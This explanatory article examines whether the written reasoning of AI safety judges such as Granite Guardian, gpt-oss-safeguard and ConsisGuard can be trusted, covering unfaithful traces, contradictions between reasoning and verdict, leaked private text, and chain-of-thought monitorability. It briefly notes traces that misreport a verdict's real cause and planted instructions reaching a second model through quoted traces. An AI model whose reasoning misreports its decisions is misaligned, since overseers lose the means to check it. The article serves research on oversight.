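# How far the written reasoning of AI safety judges can be trusted

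## What is a safety judge, and what is the reasoning it writes?

A safety judge is a language model that labels text as allowed or not allowed under a safety policy. Researchers also call it a guard model or a guardrail. Companies that run chatbots use one to check the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, or the answer before the user sees it, and other software blocks or passes the text according to the label. Safety judges can also check text from outside chatbot conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests, for example, that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating and a review site could use it to screen out fake reviews.

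Older judges mostly return only a label. Developers build them by training a classifier on thousands of examples that people have marked safe or unsafe. OpenAI points out that such a classifier is never given the policy and instead learns whatever the unsafe examples have in common. Many newer judges write out reasoning along with the label. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists these reasoning-based judges separately from classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. They are already in use, and OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches before October 2025.

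The label is the judge's verdict, and the reasoning text is its trace, also known as its chain of thought or rationale. Unlike a label alone, a trace seems to give a reason for the verdict. People want to use that reason to correct a badly worded policy, explain a blocked message, or decide whether to overrule the judge. How far they can rely on the trace for these purposes depends on what kind of thing it is.

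### What goes in and what comes out

A judge assesses content against a policy, which is a set of written rules or built-in risk categories. Some developers train the categories into the model, while others let the user supply written rules with each item, so the policy can change without retraining the model.

IBM's Granite Guardian models accept both. According to the card for the newer version, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, released in April 2026, the prompt starts with the conversation. The next block contains an instruction to reason or to answer at once, then the criterion in ordinary English, then a fixed rule to return "yes" if the text meets the criterion and "no" if it does not. "Yes" therefore means that the judge has found a problem when the criterion describes a harm, but the model also accepts criteria such as "each line starts with a capital letter", for which "yes"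 means that the text passes.

When reasoning is on, the model writes the trace between one pair of markers and its yes-or-no verdict between another. IBM Research's sample code for version 4.1 deletes the trace before extracting the verdict, so a program built this way blocks on a "yes" whatever the trace contains. A person who later opens the log sees the trace and verdict side by side, which makes it look as if the trace determined the verdict.

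Some designers do intend the trace to settle the verdict. In *RSafe* (2025), a paper on training reasoning judges, the judge is a function with two stages. Write *x* for the content, *S* for the policy, *r* for the trace and *y* for the verdict. Then

r = G_reason(x, S)

y = G_decision(r)

The second stage takes only the trace as input, so the content can affect the verdict only by way of the trace. If a judge really worked like this, anyone could follow a block back to the violation named in the reasoning, which is the benefit that *RSafe* claims for the design. But a language model that writes trace and verdict in one pass does not satisfy the second equation automatically. It produces text from left to right, each piece conditioned on everything before it, and the probability of the whole output is

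P(r, y | x, S) = P(r | x, S) × P(y | r, x, S)

The last factor still includes the content *x*. The verdict can therefore come from the trace, directly from the content, or from both, and the written text looks the same in each case.

Developers grade verdicts by comparing them with human labels. Recall is the share of harmful items that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and the judge catches 40 of them but also flags 19 of the 950 harmless ones, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 2%. Most papers on safety judges report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 40 out of 59, so the F1 score is about 73%. None of these numbers depends on the trace, so a judge could write nonsense in every trace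 and still have a perfect F1 score.

### A worked example

IBM's documentation for Granite Guardian includes a short example. The user's message is "Hi, you can use my SSN : 123-1234-1245." SSN stands for Social Security number, which the United States government uses to identify people for tax and benefits. The judge checks whether the message contains personal or sensitive personal information as part of a prompt, a criterion written by the person using the judge. Its reasoning mode is on.

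The trace has six short paragraphs. The judge first restates the task and quotes the message. It then identifies the number as the user's Social Security number, calls this highly sensitive, and says disclosure could lead to identity theft and fraud. In the next paragraph, it lists its findings and adds that the user's offer creates a risk if someone handles the number carelessly. It then says it will "brainstorm new ideas", but returns to the consequences of mishandling and concludes that flagging the message is crucial. In the last two paragraphs, it reviews its earlier steps, finds no ambiguity and confirms the risk. The final sentence gives the score as yes because there is a risk, and the verdict is "yes".

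IBM Research uses the same message in the card for version 4.1, where the judge runs with reasoning off and returns "yes" with no trace.

### Four designs

Safety judges differ in where their policy comes from and in whether they write their reasoning before or after the verdict. Four judges from 2025 cover most of this range.

The judge in the worked example, described in IBM Research's model card *Granite Guardian 3.3 8B* (2025), has eight billion parameters and an optional "think" mode. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in a larger and a smaller version and reads whatever policy the developer supplies at run time. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reasons in steps and then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. The judge in *THINKGUARD*, by Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), instead gives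 its verdict first, then the categories of harm, and then an explanation, which they call a critique.

| Judge | Developer | Source of the policy | Order of output | Control over the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | IBM Research | Built-in criteria, or one that the user writes | Trace, then yes or no | On or off |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | A written policy, supplied with the content at run time | Trace, then decision | Low, medium or high effort |
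| GuardReasoner | Liu and colleagues | Learned from labelled data, with no fixed list of categories | Trace, then three labels | Always on |
| ThinkGuard | Wen and colleagues | Guidelines with risk categories | Verdict, categories, then critique | User can take the verdict alone |

Other safety judges combine these features differently. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, for instance, applies a policy written by the user and has a reasoning mode that the user can switch off.

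There is a practical reason for the switch. Liu and colleagues compared their eight-billion-parameter judge, GuardReasoner, with a model of the same size that they had trained only on labels. The label-only model wrote about 17 tokens per query (a token is a word or a piece of one) and took 14 milliseconds, while GuardReasoner wrote about 260 tokens and took 36 milliseconds. The difference is negligible for one message but would matter to a platform with billions of them, and more reasoning does not always lead to better verdicts.

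ThinkGuard, the model from Wen and colleagues, chooses a verdict based on the prompt and response, then writes a critique with that verdict already in its context. The critique therefore can't affect the verdict on that run. This makes it post-hoc reasoning, which justifies a verdict the model has already reached. A trace written before the verdict might also be post-hoc, if the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing, but the order of the output wouldn't show it.

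### What the developers warn about

IBM Research warns in the 3.3 card, from August 2025, that traces may contain unsafe, inappropriate or misleading content and are "not guaranteed to be factually accurate ...". It advises users to validate outputs independently before relying on them for decisions.

The card for version 4.1 has a shorter warning that traces may contain unsafe content and "may not be faithful", which in the usual sense of the word means that they may not reflect what led the model to its answer. The new warning omits the advice to validate. Elsewhere in the card, IBM Research recommends the thinking mode to users who want "interpretable justifications", but the justifications they get may not be the real ones.

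Not every user will see the warning. In May 2026, the scope-of-use list on IBM's documentation page matched the one in the 3.3 card almost line for line, but it omitted the line about traces. Ollama, a service that lets people run models on their own machines, also omits the warning from its *Granite Guardian 4.1* page, although the page advertises the reasoning trace as a feature.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), released on the same day in October 2025 as the gpt-oss-safeguard models, warns that their chains of thought can contain hallucinated material, including language that reflects neither OpenAI's own safety policies nor the policy the developer has supplied. This can happen because training did not directly push the reasoning text towards any particular content or wording. OpenAI chose this deliberately, and refers to a position paper it joined with other laboratories. The paper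 asks developers to consider how their decisions affect the monitorability of chains of thought, which is roughly whether people can still learn about a model by reading them. A model under pressure to write respectable reasoning might learn to do so while doing something else.

That trade-off seems defensible, but it creates a problem for the judge's user. OpenAI argues for supplying the policy at run time on the grounds that the judge reasons from that text, but according to the warning, the reasoning may depart from it.

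Neither developer reports how often bad traces occur. IBM Research's benchmark tables and OpenAI's classification results cover only verdicts. A user learns that bad traces occur, but cannot tell from either document whether the rate is one in ten cases or one in ten thousand.

### Five ways a trace can fail

The warnings mix several different faults, which are easier to tell apart in an invented example. A neighbourhood forum's only rule forbids posting a private person's home address. Someone writes, "Dana Reed at 14 Mill Lane let her dog bark all night again. Someone should go round and shout at her." The correct verdict is "not allowed". A judge might write any of the lines below about this post.

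- *Unsafe content* is harmful or private text in the trace itself. "The post reveals that Dana Reed lives at 14 Mill Lane." The line is accurate, and anyone with access to the log now has the address.
- *Policy grounding* is whether the trace applies the right rule correctly to the actual content. "The rule forbids naming private people, and the post names Dana Reed." The forum has no such rule.
- *Entailment* is whether the verdict follows from the trace. "The post gives a private home address, which the rule forbids, so the post is allowed." The reasoning points one way and the verdict goes the other.
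- *Completeness* is whether the trace mentions everything that bears on the verdict or that moved the model. "The post is a complaint about a barking dog, and the rule does not forbid complaints." Every word is true and the address has vanished.
- *Faithfulness* is whether the trace truly reflects what produced the verdict. "The post is not allowed because it gives a private home address." Suppose, though, that the model in fact reacted to the angry tone, and would have returned the same verdict with the address deleted. The line then misreports the cause.

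A checker, which can be a person, a program or a second model that tests the trace, can find most of these faults. Given the policy, the post, the trace and the verdict, a careful checker could find the leaked address, the imaginary rule, the contradiction and the missing fact. The same checker would miss the unfaithful line, because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong. Finding that fault takes evidence about the model, such as a second run on an altered post. A checker can test completeness only partly from the text, since it can notice that the trace omits the address but not that it omits the influence of tone.

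The accuracy of a judge's verdicts is little help in assessing its reasoning. A judge could correctly decide that the post is not allowed even if its reasoning printed the address, invented a rule or hid the role of tone.

Between them, IBM Research and OpenAI warn about unsafe content, poor grounding, incompleteness and unfaithfulness, but neither explicitly mentions missing entailment. *RSafe* defines its second stage to include consistency between rationale and verdict, but this states a design goal and does not show that a trained model meets it. Liu and colleagues are more cautious about their own judge. They acknowledge that comparing its reasoning with its final prediction might reveal discrepancies, and they leave the fuller study to future work.

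### The trace as argument and the trace as report

IBM's *Granite guardian models*, a page of instructions for running version 3.3, shows part of another short trace. The judge checks the message "You suck" for general harm. It writes that the word "suck" is derogatory, and that friends might take it as playful banter but it would be inappropriate and harmful in a professional setting. The verdict is "yes".

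Someone who reads this reasoning will probably conclude that there are considerations on both sides, and that the model weighed them, found the case fairly close and judged it harmful. The reader can check the first conclusion from the text alone, by seeing whether the considerations are any good. The second conclusion is about what happened inside the model, and good considerations are weak evidence for that.

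Under the first belief, the trace is an argument for the verdict, to be judged on its merits whatever caused the verdict. Under the second, it is a report, which serves as evidence of how the model reached the verdict. A trace can be a good argument but an inaccurate report, or an accurate report but a bad argument.

The line about Dana Reed's address, "The post is not allowed because it gives a private home address," is hard to fault as an argument. It applies the forum's only rule to the relevant fact, and the verdict follows. A moderator could send it to the author of the post as a good reason for removal. But if the model was reacting to tone, the line is false as a report of what led to the verdict. A developer who believed it would expect the judge to allow an equally angry post with no address in it, and would be surprised when the judge wrongly flagged such posts.

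If the line with the imaginary rule is faithful, the model misread the policy as a ban on naming people and flagged the post for that reason. The trace is worthless as an argument, and no moderator should send it to anyone, but it is useful to the developer as a report of why the judge flagged the post. The developer can use it to find the misreading, predict that the judge will also flag a post thanking a named neighbour for the loan of a ladder, and see which sentence of the policy may need rewriting.

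So grounding and entailment matter mainly to someone who wants an argument, and faithfulness to someone who wants a report. Completeness matters to both, though they would look for different omissions. Unsafe content is harmful in either case, since even a sound argument can expose someone's address.

Developers tend to switch between treating a judge's written reasoning as a report of how it reached its decision and treating it as an argument for that decision. When OpenAI announced gpt-oss-safeguard, it told developers that they could review the chain of thought "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions", which treats the reasoning as a report. Wen and colleagues define the critique as a justification of a label already given, which makes it an argument, but they also present it as a solution to the difficulty of telling why a guardrail made a particular prediction.

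The evaluation of explanations in *GuardReasoner* has the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues took cases in which their judge disagreed with the dataset's original label, showed three annotators the judge's prediction and explanation, and asked them to label each case afresh. They report an agreement rate of 93.8% and used the new labels to correct the benchmarks. This is some evidence that the explanations help people spot labelling errors, although seeing the judge's prediction first may have swayed the annotators. Liu and colleagues call this kind of agreement a "crude proxy for explainability" in their limitations section. An annotator who accepts the argument in an explanation could have accepted the same argument from a model that reached its label in an entirely different way.

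## Can a judge's reasoning contain harmful or confidential text?

A judge's task makes it hard to keep harmful text out of the trace. To explain why a message breaks a rule, the judge has to refer to the part that breaks it, and the easiest way is to quote it. Reading or storing the quoted text can do harm even if nobody relies on the judge's reasoning.

In IBM's Social Security example, the trace begins by quoting the user's message, including the number. The rest of the trace never repeats the number, and the argument for the verdict doesn't need it. IBM's sample code for version 3.3 extracts the trace and prints it under the verdict. If a developer adapts that code and sends the output to a log that also records messages, the company stores the number twice, and deleting the original message doesn't remove the copy in the trace.

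The number is evidently made up, since it has eleven digits and a real one has nine. A filter that searched the log for nine digits in the usual grouping would miss it, as well as a home address or a medical diagnosis written out in a sentence.

### How unsafe text gets in

Harmful or confidential text gets into a judge's reasoning most simply when the judge copies it from its input, and some training methods encourage this. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a judge for text, images, video and audio, and includes the prompts used to produce example reasoning traces. The model writing the traces was told to "find as many harmful elements as possible" and cover them in the reasoning. In a second prompt, an auditor was told to check that the reasoning covered all of them. This is sensible if the aim is completeness, but a judge trained on such traces learns to list the harmful parts of whatever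 it reads. It can do this without quoting them, but quoting is an easy way to show that nothing is missing.

Some content is harmful only to readers who understand it, such as a post that uses a code word for a drug. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises developers to write policies that catch "subtle, coded or indirect violations". (ROOST is a non-profit that supports open-source tools for online safety.) To apply such a policy, the judge has to work out what the code word means. If the trace explains the meaning in plain English, it can be more harmful than the post, because most readers of the post would not have understood the code word.

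A judge's reasoning can also add details that were not in the content being judged. The clearest examples come from general reasoning models rather than judges, so they are indirect evidence. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked about getting a prohibited item past airport security. Its final answer refused to help, but its reasoning had already described ways of hiding the item. A judge's reasoning about the same question might also include such methods, since naming one would support a verdict that the question is dangerous.

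Added details may be false as well as harmful. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026), a paper on judges that read images as well as text, warns that an invented rationale can make a wrong decision look well justified and so lead to unjustified removals. An invented detail about a real person may also be defamatory. When OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models on questions about people, without web access, the larger model answered 51% incorrectly and the smaller one 56%. Those were chat answers rather than reasoning traces, but they suggest that neither model is a reliable source of background on a post's author.

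There is less evidence about whether judges write slurs and stereotypes of their own. OpenAI ran both models on the BBQ benchmark, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. They scored an encouraging 93% and 91% on those questions, but the test again graded chat answers.

One failure reported in *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to harmful text. The paper's judge, which screens the reasoning of other models, read a trace that compared a patient's symptoms to fictional characters in a way that Li and colleagues considered demeaning. The judge passed the trace as safe, and its analysis praised the "thoughtful and creative approach". The analysis contains no slur, but it approves of the comparisons.

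Finally, a judge's reasoning can reveal the judge's own instructions. A developer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard puts the policy in the system message, and the model reasons through it clause by clause, so its reasoning may well repeat it. Someone who learns exactly what a spam rule forbids can write messages that just comply with it. The policy may also contain unpleasant text, because ROOST and OpenAI recommend including four to six short examples of allowed and forbidden content.

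OpenAI tested whether a user's message could extract the exact system prompt from these models. The larger model scored 99.3% for resisting and the smaller one 86.7%. These scores measure resistance to deliberate extraction, but a judge can also reveal its policy without being tricked, by citing it in the trace as part of its normal work.

### Mentioning, endorsing and extending

Suppose the neighbourhood forum's judge is reviewing the post about Dana Reed and her dog. Its reasoning can mention the harmful content, as in "The post gives her address as 14 Mill Lane", but shouldn't endorse or extend it. "She deserves a visit" would endorse it. "Mill Lane is the short road behind the school, so she would be easy to find" would extend it, by giving readers help finding her that the post didn't give.

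A judge's reasoning can do harm by quoting some kinds of text, even when the judge disapproves of what it quotes. An address or a password is just as useful to a stalker or a thief inside quotation marks, and working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous. Quoting a slur to explain why a post breaks the rules is very different from using it, and most readers will see the difference.

A judge can often explain its decision without quoting the content it judged. In the user guide's sample rationale, the content "compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing". A moderator can identify the kind of violation from this without rereading the insult. However, the developer requests this short rationale as part of the final output, and the model writes its raw reasoning separately, before that output. A rationale free of harmful or confidential text therefore doesn't show that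 the raw reasoning is free of it too.

### Why OpenAI leaves the trace alone

The obvious remedy is to train the judge to write cleaner traces, which OpenAI deliberately avoided with gpt-oss-safeguard.

Penalising offensive text in a judge's reasoning may hide a bias without removing it. For example, a judge might flag posts in a certain dialect because it associates the dialect with crime. If it wrote this down, the sentence would be offensive, but a developer who read it would discover the bias. If the developer instead penalised offensive sentences in training, the judge could avoid the penalty by losing the bias or by no longer writing it down, and its written reasoning would look equally clean in both cases.

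Because gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning traces weren't trained to look clean, they can contain the invented and off-policy language that OpenAI warns about. OpenAI says it accepts this because understanding how the models reason about a policy is critical to using them well. The case for this choice rests on the general argument that such training makes traces less revealing. OpenAI's report doesn't include an experiment showing this for gpt-oss-safeguard.

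That argument seems fairly strong, because a developer can black out a number in a finished trace but can't recover a reason that the model has learned not to write. It assumes that someone reads the raw traces, since a platform that stores them without reading them takes on all of the risk without any benefit.

*GuardReasoner-Omni*, by contrast, uses an auditor whose prompt sets standards for the wording of example traces. Training a judge to imitate the approved traces directly shapes how it writes its reasoning.

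### Where the trace goes

If developers leave a model's reasoning alone in training, whoever handles it afterwards has to screen it for harmful or confidential text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show raw reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. It recommends showing a summary instead, written by a second model that reviews the reasoning and blocks anything harmful. This guidance is for gpt-oss, the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, but both reasons apply at least as strongly to a judge.

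A platform may still want to show the trace to a user who asks why something disappeared. If the judge blocked the user's own message, quoting it reveals nothing new to them, although the rest of the trace may reveal the rule. The danger is greater when the judge blocked a chatbot's answer, because the user has not seen that answer and a trace that quotes it would show them the blocked text.

Moderators are a more natural audience for a judge's reasoning. ROOST and OpenAI suggest connecting gpt-oss-safeguard to review queues and moderation consoles, and expect its explanations to reduce the mental load on moderators. A short rationale could reduce that load, but a raw trace could increase it, since the moderator would read the harmful passage twice, along with anything the judge had added. Logging the reasoning also exposes it to engineers and auditors, who may have no need to see the private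 messages in it.

A trace can also become another model's input. Under OpenAI's formatting rules, developers should drop earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer, but keep it while the model is waiting for results from an outside tool. If a developer passes a judge's trace to a second model, perhaps to summarise it or handle an appeal, that model reads whatever the trace quotes, including any instructions the poster planted there. Even safety judges face this risk. In chat tests where a user's message tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored only 73% and 51% for resisting.

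Finally, developers train new judges on old traces, so any private or harmful text in those traces enters the training set and reaches anyone who downloads it. Li and colleagues restrict access to their collection of reasoning traces for this sort of reason. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) do the same in *GuardTrace-VL*, which describes a similar detector for conversations that include images.

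### Detectors for reasoning text

Software that screens ordinary chatbot answers does badly on reasoning. Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier, had an F1 score of 45% on answers from the model Grok-3 and 29% on the reasoning behind them. Reasoning is longer, and a harmful step in the middle may be followed by a safe conclusion, so researchers have built detectors and tests specifically for reasoning.

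| Source | What the detector judges | Test items | Who set the correct labels | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reasoning, given the question | 2,200 | Three human experts | 91.8% on open-source models' traces, 81.4% on commercial models' |
| Xiang and colleagues | Question, image, reasoning and answer together | 2,000 | Three models, then three human experts | 93.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompt, reasoning and answer separately | 5,000 | Three models, with humans for unresolved cases | 84.3% on reasoning, the best of 18 existing judges |

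The scores aren't comparable, because each team used its own test. Xiang and colleagues' 93.1% is higher than GPT-5's 88.9% on the same items, but it measures accuracy on whole exchanges, some of which a detector could classify correctly from the question or the answer. Li and colleagues' result is more relevant to safety judges. Their detector scored ten points lower on commercial models, whose traces it had not seen in training, which suggests that it would also lose accuracy on a safety judge's trace, another unfamiliar kind of reasoning. All three teams tested only reasoning from general models.

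A platform that wants to black out part of a trace also needs to locate the harmful part. Wu and colleagues asked the 18 judges to extract the words that supported each label, and compared these with the annotators' selections. The best judge's overlap score on reasoning was 15%. Li and colleagues report a much better result: their detector's analysis pointed to relevant evidence in 89% of 120 risky traces. But they counted an analysis as successful if it identified one relevant element, which is enough to help a human reviewer but not to redact text automatically.

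The larger problem is that these detectors may flag a trace because it describes harm. Li and colleagues tell their detector to ignore whether a discussion is educational, academic or journalistic and to consider only what it might enable. The prompt in the supplement to *GuardTrace-VL* has nearly the same rule, and adds that reasoning can count as harmful whether or not the model recognised the danger. Both teams use a middle label, "potentially harmful", for text that hints at a harmful method without giving usable steps, and count it as harmful when they calculate F1.

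These rules make sense because people who want dangerous information often claim to be students or novelists, and a refusal at the end of a trace doesn't erase the instructions in the middle. But the rules make little allowance for a text whose whole purpose is to describe harm. In an example that Li and colleagues present as a correct detector result, a model reasons about why some Americans are prejudiced against certain groups. The detector's analysis describes the reasoning as nuanced and not an endorsement of stereotypes, but still labels it potentially harmful because someone could misuse it.

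Li and colleagues' error figures are consistent with this. About one in five of the traces that the detector flagged for sexual, violent or hateful content was safe, and it mislabelled about 10% of safe traces overall. They acknowledge that it may flag educational discussions too readily. They also report a smaller check of 80 safe traces, in which reviewers found no case of the detector attributing risk to harmless content. A 10% error rate would produce about eight such cases, so those 80 traces were probably easier than average.

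A safety judge's trace would be hard for such a detector to classify. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, which involves a request for an executive's home address, the detector's analysis lists the same kinds of public source as the reasoning it flagged. That analysis is arguably "potentially harmful" too, by the detector's definition. A platform that used the detector to screen its judge's traces might therefore withhold many of the explanations for correctly blocked messages, which are the explanations people most want to see.

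Treating "potentially harmful" as safe would reduce the problem, but more harmful text would be missed. When Li and colleagues tried this on a set of ordinary chatbot answers, precision rose from 83% to 96% and recall fell from 88% to 72%.

### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often safety judges' own traces contain unsafe text. The closest is from Wu and colleagues, who labelled 46% of their 5,000 reasoning traces unsafe. This is indirect evidence at best, because the traces came from general models answering questions, not safety judges. Also, 57% of the prompts were unsafe, and two of the four models had been deliberately modified to suppress refusals. The figure could have been very different with other prompts and unmodified models.

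It is unclear whether the rate for judges would be higher or lower. A judge has less reason to write out instructions, because it isn't trying to answer the question, but it has more reason to quote the text it is judging.

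## Does the reasoning apply the policy correctly, and does the verdict follow from it?

A judge can misapply the policy in its reasoning, or it can reason correctly and then return a verdict that contradicts the reasoning. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing the reasoning with the verdict. A misapplied policy is harder to notice because the verdict may follow from the mistake, so the reader has to check the reasoning against the policy and the content.

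A verdict can contradict the judge's reasoning in either direction. Suppose someone on the neighbourhood forum writes, "Tom Hale has moved to 9 Orchard Row, if anyone wants to send a card." The judge reasons that the post gives a private person's home address, which the rule forbids, but returns "allowed". This is under-enforcement, where the judge finds a violation in its trace but gives a safe verdict. Another member offers a free sofa for collection from the church hall. The judge reasons that the rule doesn't apply because nobody lives in the church hall, but returns "not allowed". This is over-enforcement, where the judge finds no violation in its trace but gives an unsafe verdict. Software that acts on the verdicts would publish Tom's address and remove the sofa advert, although the judge reasoned correctly both times.

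*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes these contradictions as a gap between deliberation and enforcement, and trains a judge to close it. The method also tries to improve how the judge applies the policy, since a verdict that follows from bad reasoning is unreliable.

### Wrong descriptions and wrong rules

Some of the clearest measurements of misdescribed content come from judges that read memes. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, from Harbin Institute of Technology, split each rationale into small factual claims about the image and used a model to check each claim against the picture. When a seven-billion-parameter model reasoned in the ordinary way, the image supported between 73% and 81% of its claims, depending on the dataset. Claims about the properties of things in the picture, or the relations between them, failed more often than claims about what was there.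 These properties and relations often determine whom a meme is attacking.

A judge can also describe a meme accurately and flag it correctly, but name the wrong target. The Harbin team calls this mis-attribution. Their attribution score combines it with two other errors, inventing a harm in a harmless meme and finding no harm in a harmful one. Both of these errors involve a wrong verdict, so the score measures the accuracy of the verdicts as well as the quality of the reasons.

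Even so, the attribution score can fall while accuracy rises. On a dataset of misogynous memes, a 32-billion-parameter model classified 69% correctly with ordinary reasoning and 83% with DeepEyes, a method that inspects parts of the image before answering. But with DeepEyes, the share of supported claims fell from 81% to 74%, and the attribution score fell from 89% to 79%.

The team then trained the smaller model with a reward for claims that the image supported, and the share of supported claims rose to between 94% and 98%. The reward used the same kind of score as the test, so a large gain isn't surprising. More accurate descriptions don't always come with better reasons, since the attribution score rose by ten points on the misogyny dataset but by only 0.2 points on a set of political memes.

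A judge that reads a written policy may similarly react to the content in general and pay little attention to the rules. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by deleting from the policy only the rule that the content broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave the new correct verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised judge that they ran without written reasoning, did so in only 36%. When they shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't matter, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%.

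The paper concludes that specialised training weakened the judge's ability to reason about policies. That may be right, but the models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The test examines only verdicts, but it matters for reasoning traces because a judge that would flag a post under any policy can still cite whichever rule fits best. The citation would look correct until someone deleted the rule and saw the same verdict.

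### How ConsisGuard scores a trace

Wang and colleagues treat a judge's work as a chain from policy (C) to reasoning trace (R) to verdict (Y). The policy, which they call a safety constitution, covers 25 categories of risk. They consider a judge reliable only if its reasoning applies the policy correctly and its verdict follows from that reasoning.

They score each link. With X for the content and J for a model that acts as evaluator, the scores are

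S_pg = J_pg(C, X, R)

S_de = J_de(R, Y)

S_pec = λ S_pg + (1 − λ) S_de

The first score measures policy grounding and the second measures entailment. The third is their weighted sum, which the paper calls policy execution consistency. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much grounding contributes to the sum.

Under the scoring instructions, the evaluator rates entailment from 1 to 10. A trace gets 10 if it fully supports the verdict and 1 to 3 if the two reach opposite conclusions. But the evaluator also sees the original content and must deduct two points for each type of harm that the reasoning missed. A low entailment score can therefore mean that the verdict contradicts the trace or that the trace missed a type of harm. In the equation, the evaluator gets only R and Y, which suggests a cleaner measure than the one in the instructions.

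The weighted sum can hide a failure in one of its parts. Suppose the evaluator gives the trace about Tom Hale's address 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment, since the judge applied the rule perfectly and then ignored its own conclusion. If λ is 0.7, the total is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

A vaguer but coherent trace that scores 7 on both parts gets a total of 7. A developer who kept only traces that scored at least 7.5 would keep the contradictory trace and discard the coherent one. With equal weights, the contradictory trace would score 6 and the coherent one 7, so the ranking depends on λ. Wang and colleagues don't report the value they used. Setting a separate minimum for each score would avoid the problem whatever the weight.

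### Training a judge to follow its own reasoning

Wang and colleagues first used the scores to select training data. They took labeled examples from the data that Liu and colleagues used for GuardReasoner. For each example, they gave a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, the policy, the content and the correct label, and had it write a rationale. They discarded rationales whose weighted sum of scores fell below a threshold, then trained models with three and seven billion parameters to produce the remaining rationales and their labels.

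The teacher wrote each rationale for an answer it already had, so the student learns from post-hoc reasoning.

A model might learn to write plausible rationales while reaching its verdicts some other way. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this with a second stage of training that works on the model's internal activations. They use causal tracing, which finds the parts of a model that affect a given output. This identifies two sets of attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions in the text. One set matters most for writing the rationale and the other for choosing the verdict. They add up the average activations in each set to get two vectors, v_R for the rationale and v_Y for the verdict.

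They then compute the same vectors from highly consistent traces, which gives the reference values v_R* and v_Y*, and penalise the model for departing from them:

L = |v_R − v_R*|² + |v_Y − v_Y*|² + η |(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)|²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its reference. The third compares the difference between the vectors with the difference between their references, and η sets its weight. This term is zero when both vectors match their references exactly, and when they don't, it adds a larger penalty if they drift in different directions than if they drift in the same direction. A further penalty keeps the model's output close to what it was after the first stage.

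To check that the choice of heads mattered, Wang and colleagues also tried aligning random heads and the activations in the model's last layer. Both gave lower F1 scores than aligning the heads they had selected. This is reasonable evidence that the method finds something useful for classification, but weaker evidence about the link between reasoning and verdict, because a model can have activations like those behind consistent traces without using its reasoning in the same way.

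Wang and colleagues say that the finished judge receives the constitution along with the content, but the prompt printed in their appendix tells the model to follow the risk categories strictly and doesn't list them. If they tested the judge with that prompt, it was applying a policy learned in training, and the results are little evidence of how well it would apply a new one.

### Does higher consistency mean better verdicts?

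Wang and colleagues tested ConsisGuard on five benchmarks of users' prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis SafetyTest, HarmBench and WildGuardTest) and five of chatbots' responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTestResponse and WildGuardTest). The seven-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 score of 81.58% on prompts and 81.65% on responses, compared with 80.82% and 81.22% for the eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. These improvements are small, and the tables give no margins of error.

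The main claim, though, is that ConsisGuard reduces contradictions. Wang and colleagues count a contradiction when the entailment score falls below a second threshold, and sort the cases into under-enforcement and over-enforcement. A chart shows both becoming less common when they filter the training traces, and still less common when they align the activations. But the paper and its appendix don't give the number of cases of each type. A platform would want those numbers, since under-enforcement lets harmful posts through while over-enforcement removes harmless ones.

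The paper reports average consistency for several versions of the seven-billion-parameter judge. Two of these replace the activation alignment with other training methods. One uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. The other uses KTO, a related method that learns from single outputs marked good or bad.

| Version of the judge | Consistency on prompts | F1 on prompts | Consistency on responses | F1 on responses |
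|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.02 or 8.39 | 69.94% | 8.42 or 8.50 | 68.05% |
| Without the filtered traces | 9.13 | 75.90% | 9.30 | 77.85% |
| Without activation alignment | 9.11 | 81.10% | 9.09 | 80.78% |
| KTO | 9.30 | 77.30% | 9.46 | 76.28% |
| DPO | 9.65 | 80.69% | 9.71 | 80.88% |
| Full ConsisGuard | 9.36 or 9.39 | 81.58% | 9.40 to 9.42 | 81.65% |

Some cells have more than one value because the paper's tables give different figures. The base model's consistency on prompts is 8.02 in one table and 8.39 in another, although its F1 scores are identical in both. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may come from scoring the same outputs twice, and if so, the scores are too noisy to support some of the paper's comparisons. For example, activation alignment raised consistency on prompts from 9.11 to 9.39, a smaller difference than the one between the base model's two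 scores.

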